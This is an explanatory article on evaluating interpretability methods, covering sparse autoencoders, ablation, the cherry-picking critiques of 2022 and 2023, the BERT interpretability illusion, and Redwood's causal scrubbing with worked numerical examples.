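# Quantitative evaluation of sparse autoencoders and circuits as an answer to cherry-picking

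## Features, circuits, sparse autoencoders and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. Researchers therefore look for parts of the network whose function they can describe. Around 2022 and 2023, critics complained that researchers had hand-picked the examples they published. The field has since produced scores, controls and benchmarks, such as SAEBench, a shared set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Most of this work evaluates sparse autoencoders or circuits, and much of it relies on an experimental operation called ablation.

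### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every point in the stack, the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activations at that point. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The list passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers in the first model and 1,024 in the second. A list of 512 numbers is also a point, or an arrow, in a space of 512 dimensions, and interpretability papers use the two descriptions interchangeably.

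A single entry of the activation vector is the obvious thing to study first. In layers where the architecture treats each entry separately, researchers call the entry a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as the several in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves, but many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who labelled the language-model neuron from a few Korean examples would miss the citations.

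Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though the exact definition has been hard to settle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The second excludes anything a network has learned that people have no concept for. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had the third in mind when writing, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the network represents the feature's presence by adding some multiple of that direction to its activations. A famous early example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus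 "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

A 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because the presence of one feature slightly shifts the readings for others. If each feature is rare, overlapping features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

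*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each on (1) or off (0), share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature is read as on if h is positive, and the second if h is negative. This readout fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently in 5 percent of inputs, this happens in one input out of 400. A purely linear readout, which cannot discard values of the wrong sign, never accounts for more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are.

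Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions will both show up in both neurons if the directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, even though each feature has its own dimension. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely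 useful.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and only a few are present at a time, then it might be possible to recover them from activations alone, without a list of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose on a large store of activations from the model under study. For an activation x it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

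x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc and the list of offsets b_enc are learned, and σ sets negative values to zero or applies a stricter cut-off. The result z is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and each entry is a latent. The second line rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space and corresponds to one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the constant b_dec. The columns together form the dictionary.

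The dictionary is much larger than the activation it describes. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the open model Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the model's activations.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the average of

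‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values. The constant λ sets the balance: a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty has a side effect, in that training can lower it by shrinking the active latents' values without switching any of them off. Later designs get around this in various ways. The TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input, so that the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

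Cunningham and colleagues called the dictionary entries "features", as most early papers did. Many researchers now call them "latents", because a latent may not match any feature of the model, and an evaluation has to test whether it does.

Papers on SAEs nearly always report two numbers. L0 is the average number of active (non-zero) latents per token. Korznikov and colleagues used values from 80 to 320, so that at L0 = 160 about 0.2 percent of their Gemma latents are active at once. Explained variance is

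1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned the mean every time would score 0.

A made-up example illustrates both. Suppose activations have two entries, and four inputs give the activations in the table, with mean (2, 2). Dictionary A contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B contains those two and a third, (0.6, 0.8). The two dictionaries produce the same reconstructions.

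| Input | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Active latents, A | Active latents, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Explained variance is 1 − 0.5/6.5, or about 0.92, for both dictionaries. L0 is 1.0 for A and 0.75 for B. B looks better because it gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. But suppose the network really stores two features, "this text is French" on the first direction and "this text is a question" on the second. Dictionary B then has a separate latent for French questions, and its "French" latent stays at zero on them. Anyone who read that latent as a French detector would be wrong about input 3. The sparsity penalty still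 favours B, and Shi and colleagues describe this pressure in SAEs on real models, where a latent for a specific case activates instead of a more general one.

Explained variance can also mislead, because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how the model uses that direction. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Overwriting the activations along that direction on every token after the first barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained mainly to preserve the output had two latents there.

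Conversely, a modest reconstruction error can substantially worsen a model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Circuits and ablation

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point in the network, while a circuit is a claim about how the model gets from input to output on a particular task. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter of OpenAI, among others, proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network by studying the connections between its neurons.

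Researchers state such a claim precisely by representing the model as a graph. The nodes are components, typically attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLPs (blocks of neurons that process each token on its own). The edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches a later one. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges that supposedly carries out the behaviour. Nodes can also be larger or smaller components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists circuits whose nodes are whole layers, single neurons or sparse features.

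Ablation is the main way to test the claim. The researcher overwrites an activation during a run and observes how the output changes. One can ablate a single component to see whether the behaviour depends on it, or everything outside a proposed circuit to see how much of the behaviour survives (the circuit's faithfulness). The value that replaces the original activation can affect the results more than one might expect.

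In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". Partway through this run, the activations encode that the text is English, that the sentence states where something is, and that the thing is the Colosseum.

**Zero ablation** replaces the component's activation with zeros. This removes all the information the component carries, so the test shows only whether the model needs any of it. If the model no longer outputs "Rome", the cause may be missing information about the landmark or about the language. Zero is also not a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component's activation to be zero by default, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says that zeros typically put a network in a state unlike those that occurred in training.

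**Mean ablation** replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. If the prompts are English sentences of the form "The Louvre is in", each with a different landmark, averaging removes the information about which landmark is named but keeps what the prompts share, such as their grammar. The test then shows whether the model needs the component to tell one landmark from another. Averaging over random web pages would remove the grammar as well, so the same component could get a different result.

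**Resampling ablation** replaces the component's activation with its activation from a run on one other prompt. If that prompt is "The Louvre is in", the component carries the wrong landmark, and the researcher checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". If it is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and only the language changes. Replacing the activation of a component that stores landmarks would affect the output a lot in the Louvre test and hardly at all in the Italian one.

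Mean and resampling ablation can give different results even on the same set of prompts. Suppose a component outputs +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces its output with 0, a value the later layers never receive in normal running, while resampling replaces it with +3 or −3, which they do receive. *The Hydra Effect* favours resampling for this reason, as probably the most principled option, though also harder to implement. No choice is correct for every purpose, but readers need to know which one a paper made, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that authors often leave the replacement value and the reference prompts implicit.

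Ablating a component can also change nothing even though the model uses it, because a second component is enough to produce "Rome" on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also running the experiment in reverse, by starting from the Louvre prompt, pasting in one activation from the Colosseum run, and checking whether the model outputs "Rome". This detects each of the two redundant components but misses components that work only in combination, which ordinary ablation finds easily.

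### The missing answer key

An image classifier is easy to grade because its test set comes with labels, but interpretability has no such labels. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and without an agreed definition of a feature, it is unclear what a complete list would contain. A researcher who finds a circuit of twenty attention heads likewise cannot look up whether the true number is twenty-five. In their work on SAEs, Cunningham and colleagues model each activation as a sparse sum of feature vectors that they label "unknown", and hope that the SAE's dictionary matches them.

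Board games partly avoid this problem, because the moves determine the true board position. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, trained SAEs on a network that had learned to predict moves from chess transcripts. Their best SAEs scored 0.48 on a test of how well single latents detect individual facts about the board, and 0.85 on reconstructing the board from reliable latents. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, scored 0.98 on both tests, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. These tests are still incomplete, because they cover only the properties that researchers chose to specify, and a latent that tracked another aspect of the game would earn no credit.

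For ordinary language models, researchers must rely on proxies. They check whether a verbal description of a latent predicts when it is active, or whether changing the activation along the latent's direction changes the output as expected. Shi and colleagues grade such evidence on a six-level scale. A finding that some property can be read off the activations ranks near the bottom, while the top level requires an account that correctly predicts how the model will behave under changes the account was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another, since a latent can have an accurate verbal description and still correspond to nothing the network uses.

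## What critics meant by cherry-picking in 2022 and 2023

When interpretability researchers have no known correct answers to check a method against, they usually argue that it works by showing examples they chose themselves. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called cherry-picking in this literature "harmful and pervasive". Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student who co-wrote the survey, developed the criticism in a series of blog posts in 2023 and discussed them in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

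The word covered several practices, and an evaluation that rules out one of them can leave the rest untouched. The complaints come to six:

1. Selected examples: authors show their best features or circuits, rather than typical or poor ones.
2. Untested readings: authors treat an interpretation that looks right as a conclusion.
3. Uncorrected search: authors examine many candidates and report the striking ones, with no allowance for chance.
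4. Selected tasks: authors study behaviours because they are easy to explain.
5. Selected measures: authors design their own evaluation for each paper and can choose one that flatters their method.
6. No outside comparison: authors don't compare their method with simpler methods, or with methods from outside interpretability, that do the same job.

The survey directly makes the complaints about examples, untested interpretations and tasks. It also calls for shared benchmarks and for comparisons with random baselines and simple methods. Casper added the complaint about uncorrected search and spelled out the one about self-chosen measures.

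### Feature visualisation against ordinary photographs

Feature visualisation is a way to study a neuron in an image network by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image should show what the neuron detects. Chris Olah and colleagues published an influential version of the method in 2017, with a cover picture whose panels are easy to describe. Casper compared that picture with several visualisations from Microscope, OpenAI's online collection. These were much less clear, and Casper, who often works with the technique, considered them typical.

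This is weak evidence on its own, because Casper's images came from a deep layer of a different network, Inception-v4, and he did not say how many images in the collection were murky. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had already run a better test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They measured how much the synthetic pictures help people predict what a network will do. They used InceptionV1's feature maps, which are sets of units that look for the same pattern at every position in an image. Participants saw pictures that activated one feature map very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

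Ten participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic pictures made by the 2017 method, and in 92 percent with ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants gave 72 percent for synthetic pictures and 91 percent for photographs in the same format. Borowski and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had evaluated how the method affects people's understanding of a network's intermediate activations. The lack of an outside comparison mattered because the simpler alternative turned out to be better. A test on photographs could favour photographs, but Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs.

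The same study gives less support to the complaint about selected examples. Participants did slightly better on feature maps picked for being interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for synthetic pictures (p = 0.18) or for photographs (p = 0.59). Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking was a minor issue. But the experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also used only photographs from the two extremes of each map's activation range, which is the easiest version of the task. Photographs that activate a map moderately might have shown a larger difference between hand-picked and random maps.

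Casper cited the result against the 2017 paper, which had supported its reading of one neuron by showing photographs that activate it. He asked why researchers shouldn't use the photographs alone if they settle the matter. A reader replied with the reason Olah and colleagues had given, which was that several neurons can respond to similar photographs, and synthetic pictures help show which aspect of the photographs each neuron responds to. Casper accepted that synthetic pictures can add something to photographs, but he still wanted evidence from a task. He thought researchers should judge interpretability methods by the same standard as any other tool for the same job. He and his colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether these methods help people find flaws planted in a network.

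### How best cases can steer a field

Critics thought selected examples exaggerated individual results and also skewed which methods researchers developed. Suppose method A explains 5 neurons in 100 almost perfectly and gives nothing useful on the rest, while method B gives a rough but accurate account of 60. If each paper prints its three best neurons, A looks better. Other researchers then adopt and refine A, and reviewers come to expect examples as clean as A's. Eventually the field has excellent methods for a small and unrepresentative set of neurons. Casper saw this problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable when people aim at it.

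Räuker and colleagues describe a related bias towards simple mechanisms. A method that assigns each feature to one neuron can handle only features that single neurons represent, while a method that allows combinations of neurons can also handle others. If authors report only their successes on simple features, the two methods look equally good, and researchers have little reason to prefer the more general one.

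How much cherry-picking matters depends on what a method is for. One convincing example is enough to show that a network can contain a curve detector. But someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour needs to know how often the method fails, because the behaviour may be in the part of the model that the method doesn't explain.

The critics accepted this second use. Räuker and colleagues granted that individual successes can provide illustrations and specific insights, and that exploratory work should continue. Casper agreed that examples build intuition, and admitted that he too puts the rosiest ones in the first figure of his papers. He objected to papers whose whole argument rests on a series of chosen examples. He told Filan that he would "never argue that this is not useful" when discussing research aimed at basic understanding. But he thought such research took up too large a share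 of interpretability work in AI safety, and that practical applications would give a clearer signal of whether the field was making progress.

### A neuron with three meanings

Räuker and colleagues describe interpretability techniques as ways to generate hypotheses, and complain that authors often present the hypotheses as conclusions. Casper explained the difference with a neuron whose visualisation looks like a dog. The picture suggests that the neuron detects dogs. If the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the idea has passed a test, but an easy one, since the neuron could be doing something more complicated that merely correlates with dogs. He was satisfied only at a further stage, when removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, including dogs unlike those in its training data, and leaves everything else intact. (Redundant components,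 described earlier, can make a network fail this last test even when the label is right.)

The best-known evidence that plausible readings can be wrong comes from BERT, an early language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the model, drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for a special token used to summarize the sentence. They then sorted the sentences by the value of one neuron and read the ones at the top.

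For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets described events with specific dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one collection would have given the neuron a simple label and seen no sign that it didn't fit the others.

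To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
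| Top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction in activation space | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not imagining most of the patterns they reported. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

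Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions of the space, so the far end holds different sentences in each. Annotators contributed too, with one finding 23 patterns in 40 directions and another finding 40 in 25.

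Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once. Some of what a neuron tracks is therefore general, but much more of it holds only within one kind of text.

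Later researchers could reduce the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this helped with the neurons it studies, each of which raises the probability of one particular next word. The prompts that activated each neuron most came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one kind of context, and it leaves weaker activations for future work. Räuker and colleagues give a stricter general rule, that tests support an interpretation only for the kind of data they were run on.

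### Good circuits in untrained networks

Casper's main example of uncorrected search was *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on circuits. He thought its proposed circuit for detecting curves was a good hypothesis, since the neurons look related and the connections between them make sense. But a large network has a vast number of neurons and connections to choose from, and the essay presents a few coherent selections without correcting for the number of possibilities.

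Annotators in the BERT study agreed on a pattern in 14 percent of random sets, so someone who looks through ten such sets has about a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.86¹⁰) of finding at least one agreed pattern. A paper that printed only that set would look the same as a paper with a real finding. One standard correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of candidates, so that with 1,000 candidates a threshold of 5 percent becomes 0.005 percent. Another is to choose the candidate on one set of data and test it on a second.

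Circuits make the problem larger, because any subset of a model's components is a candidate circuit. A hundred components have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed how much a search through subsets can find. They gave every connection in an image network a score and a random strength (its weight), which they never changed. At every step, their algorithm kept the highest-scoring connections in each layer, set the rest to zero, and adjusted the scores to reduce the network's errors.

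A subnetwork containing 30 percent of the connections in a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, 20.6 million in all, classified 73.3 percent of images correctly on the ImageNet benchmark. A smaller standard network, ResNet-34, reached the same accuracy after ordinary training of its 21.8 million weights. The subnetwork reached 73.3 percent when the random weights within each layer were all the same size and differed only in sign, but only 68 percent when they were drawn from a bell curve.

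Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to perform well, and S the number of subnetworks. If one treats them as independent, the probability that none performs well is

(1 − q)^S

which is close to e^(−qS). With q at one in a billion and S at ten billion, it is about 0.00005. Since S grows very quickly as a network gets wider, a good subnetwork becomes almost certain to exist, and the difficulty lies only in finding it. The effect is not limited to images. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found subnetworks that translate text. With word representations from a trained model, the subnetworks reached 98 and 92 percent of the scores of two trained models.

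Casper concluded that a subnetwork that performs a task is easy to find and may reveal little about the network that contains it. In the untrained networks, for example, a subnetwork performs the task even though the whole network gives random outputs. He wondered whether the same might be partly true of the circuit for identifying indirect objects, one of the most cited results in the field.

The comparison is limited because Ramanujan and colleagues adjusted tens of millions of scores on labelled images, which amounts to a form of training. A researcher who chooses a few dozen attention heads in a trained model has far less freedom to produce a good result by selection alone. The experiment therefore leaves open whether any published circuit is an artefact. It does show that a circuit's good performance in isolation is not enough evidence, and that a search method needs to be tested on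 a randomised network to see what it returns when there is no learned circuit to find.

Casper acknowledged that some circuit studies had gone well beyond showing good performance in isolation. He thought that the study of curve detectors by Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) and the study of a small network that does modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) were thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. He also praised the ablation tests in the indirect-object study. Advocates of circuits had made concessions too. By Casper's account, *Zoom In* acknowledges that this approach can produce explanations that fail to generalise, and the 2017 paper on visualisation admits that a neuron that seems to detect one thing may be doing something more complicated.

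### Easy tasks and home-made measures

The thorough studies drew a different complaint, that they explained very simple behaviours. Casper listed curve detection, modular addition, indirect objects, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A person can work out how to do each of these without looking inside a network. Engineers use neural networks mostly for problems where nobody can write down a solution, so success on these tasks may not carry over. Casper also noted that the papers gave no details of how their authors chose the tasks. Readers could not tell whether the authors had tried and dropped other tasks, though Casper did not show that anyone had.

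In the interview with Filan, Casper connected this to the two steps of the work, which are forming a hypothesis about what a network computes and then testing it. He thought testing was tractable and gave causal scrubbing as an example of progress, but he thought forming the hypothesis was about as hard as getting a computer to write programs automatically. With an easy task, the researcher can guess the algorithm in advance and skip the harder step. Filan replied that researchers have more to go on than this suggests, because they can read every weight in the network. He added that simple problems may teach them which kinds of structure make a network understandable. Casper agreed that access to the weights would probably help in practice.

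Räuker and colleagues propose that researchers include some tasks or neurons chosen at random or by an adversary, and say explicitly if their method succeeds only in limited cases. This standard is demanding for circuits because a randomly chosen behaviour may have no compact explanation, and a failure would then be evidence about the network as well as the method.

To avoid hand-picking evidence for the complaint about selected measures, Casper searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for titles containing "interpretability". He found four, and judged that none evaluated its technique in a way an engineer would find compelling.

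| Subject of the paper | Evaluation, as Casper described it |
|---|---|
| How training examples influence a variational autoencoder, a kind of image generator | A sanity check, a visual comparison of similar images and a modest result on spotting anomalies, with no baseline |
| A logical language for questions about a model's properties | Running times on decision trees, with no alternative for comparison |
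| Removing redundant image patches in a vision transformer | Heat maps that the authors called obviously better than those of other methods |
| Training a network to give clearer heat maps | Numerical scores against a random baseline, but no comparison with similar earlier methods |

Four papers from one conference are a small sample, and none of them is about circuits or sparse autoencoders. Casper also judged them by practical usefulness, which a paper can lack without any cherry-picking. He conceded that the paper on a logical language had theoretical aims. Still, the table illustrates the narrower point, because no two papers used the same evaluation and a reader could not rank their methods. Casper also criticised an earlier paper of his own, which had tested groupings of neurons only with proxy metrics. He warned against scoring a method on the quantity that its training optimises.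 For a sparse autoencoder, this would mean treating low reconstruction error and few active latents as proof that the latents are meaningful.

Räuker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that interpretability had no widely accepted benchmarks, partly because its methods had different goals and were changing quickly. They pointed to ImageNet as a common benchmark that had driven rapid progress in image classification.

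### What an evaluation would need

The critics' own proposals, together with the experiments on BERT and on untrained networks, suggest a requirement for each complaint.

| Complaint | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Selected examples | Scores for a random sample of neurons, latents or circuits, or for all of them, with the failures included |
| Untested readings | Predictions that could turn out wrong, tested on data that played no part in forming the interpretation, and by intervening on the network |
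| Uncorrected search | The number of candidates examined, a second test on fresh data, and the result of the same search on a randomised model, dictionary or circuit |
| Selected tasks | Tasks chosen by a stated rule, by chance or by a critic, with a report of the tasks on which the method failed |
| Selected measures | A measure that other researchers also use, fixed before the results are known and distinct from the method's training objective |
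| No outside comparison | The simplest available alternative, from any field, doing the same job on the same data |

Borowski and colleagues met several of these requirements in their experiment. They included randomly chosen feature maps, asked participants for predictions that could be wrong, and tested a simple alternative. But they chose the measure themselves, applied it to one network, and used only the photographs that made the task easiest. With a shared benchmark, individual authors would no longer choose the measure, but whoever builds the benchmark could still fill it with easy tasks.

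## Causal scrubbing: testing a stated explanation by resampling activations

In December 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, directly addressed the complaint about untested interpretations. Redwood thought that interpretability researchers mostly checked their explanations with whatever method suited the case, and then relied on judgement. It wanted a method closer to automated software testing, in which a researcher would write down an explanation and a fixed procedure would derive the tests from it.

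Any explanation of a network implies that some changes to its activations are harmless. For example, if a component only registers whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should not hurt the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once and at random, and measures how well the network still performs. It is a form of resampling ablation that tests what information a component carries as well as whether the component matters.

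### The procedure

1. The researcher draws the network as a graph, in which nodes are computations and edges show which results feed into which.
2. The researcher draws the explanation as a second, smaller graph, whose nodes are quantities that a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
3. The researcher matches each node of the explanation to a node of the network. Anything in the network without a match counts as irrelevant.
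4. The algorithm picks a reference input and works backwards from the output. For each relevant node, it picks another input at random, on which the matching quantity has the same value, and then repeats the process for the nodes that feed into that one. Irrelevant nodes get their activations from any random input.
5. The algorithm compares the output with the correct answer for the reference input, and averages the result over many reference inputs.

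Redwood's own example is a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the two answers. The third number and a component C are irrelevant. Suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 7), for which the right answer is yes. One run might go as follows:

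- D should hold a yes, so the algorithm picks another input with the answer yes, say (2, 6, 0).
- The first number in (2, 6, 0) is not greater than 3, so A needs an input that agrees on this, say (1, 9, 4). A receives the 1.
- The second number in (2, 6, 0) is greater than 3, so B needs an input that agrees on that, say (7, 4, 5). B receives the 4.
- C runs on a random input, say (0, 2, 9).

D combines a "no" from A with a "yes" from B and outputs "yes". This is the right answer for the reference input, although the network never received any part of that input.

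Suppose that each of the first two numbers is greater than 3 in half of the inputs, independently. If the explanation is correct, every run gives the right answer. If a researcher missed B and thought that the network checked only the first number, B would run on a random input. The output would still be right whenever the first number was greater than 3, but otherwise it would be right only half the time, so accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 percent.

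### Loss recovered and its baseline

To judge such a fall, Redwood placed the result on a scale between the intact network and a baseline that stands for having no explanation:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_model) / (L_baseline − L_model)

Here L is the loss, a measure of error. L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. A score of 100 percent means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0 percent means they raised it as much as the baseline did.

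Redwood usually set its baseline by shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, which breaks any link between them and the network's outputs. In the example, three quarters of the answers are yes, so the outputs would match the shuffled answers 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If the loss is the error rate, the explanation without B recovers 1 − 0.25/0.375, or 33 percent. But always answering yes would be right 75 percent of the time. Against that baseline, the same explanation recovers 1 − 0.25/0.25, or 0 percent.

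In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues warn that the percentage means little as a fraction, because it can be negative or exceed 100. They use it to help compare explanations.

### A network that checks parentheses

The team first tested a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when counted from right to left. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second.

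Earlier, less formal work had suggested that two heads compare the totals and a third checks the nesting. The table gives the scores for this explanation and its successors. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. It was 0.0003 for the intact network and rose to 4.30 when the answers were shuffled. The last column recalculates the scores for a different baseline, a guesser who knows only that about 26 percent of the strings are balanced. With natural logarithms, this guesser's loss is about 0.57.

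| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered, shuffled answers | Loss recovered, informed guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare totals, a third checks nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The first two also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| As in row 2, plus where the first two heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 4% |
| As in row 2, plus what the third head receives at each position | 0.97 | 77% | −69% |
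| As in row 4, with a more accurate account of the nesting test | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Detailed accounts of all three heads combined | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Scores fell as the explanations became more detailed, because a more specific claim permits more swaps. The test of the last explanation uses up to 51 different inputs to produce a single output, so small inaccuracies add up.

The last explanation scores 72 percent when the baseline is shuffled answers, but far below zero when the baseline is an informed guess. Chan and colleagues knew that shuffled answers give a higher loss, and chose them because they wanted to explain the particular guesses the network makes, including its confident ones. The scrubbed network stays confident when the swaps make it wrong, and logarithmic loss penalises confident errors heavily. The explanation does better on accuracy. The scrubbed network classified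 82 percent of strings correctly, compared with about 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". The explanation therefore captures something real about the network, but it is less complete than the 72 percent score suggests.

An explanation can also score well when there is little evidence for one of its claims. In the third row's explanation, a first-layer head supplies the other two heads with the proportion of opening parentheses. When the team replaced that head's contribution with its output on a random input, the score fell only from 88 to 84 percent.

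### Induction in a small language model

The team next applied the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They studied two of its induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", these heads help the model predict "ley".

An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values come straight from the tokens, and the keys come from a first-layer head that records which token came before each position. In a test on web text ending in tokens for which induction is often useful, the values part alone recovered 90 percent of the loss, the keys part 79 percent and the queries part 51 percent. All three together recovered 35 percent.

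Chan and colleagues called the simple account "quite wrong", although the result hadn't surprised them. They had asked some of the researchers behind the best-known paper on induction heads to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right. Specialists evidently knew that the account left a lot out, but the published description gave readers no measure of how much.

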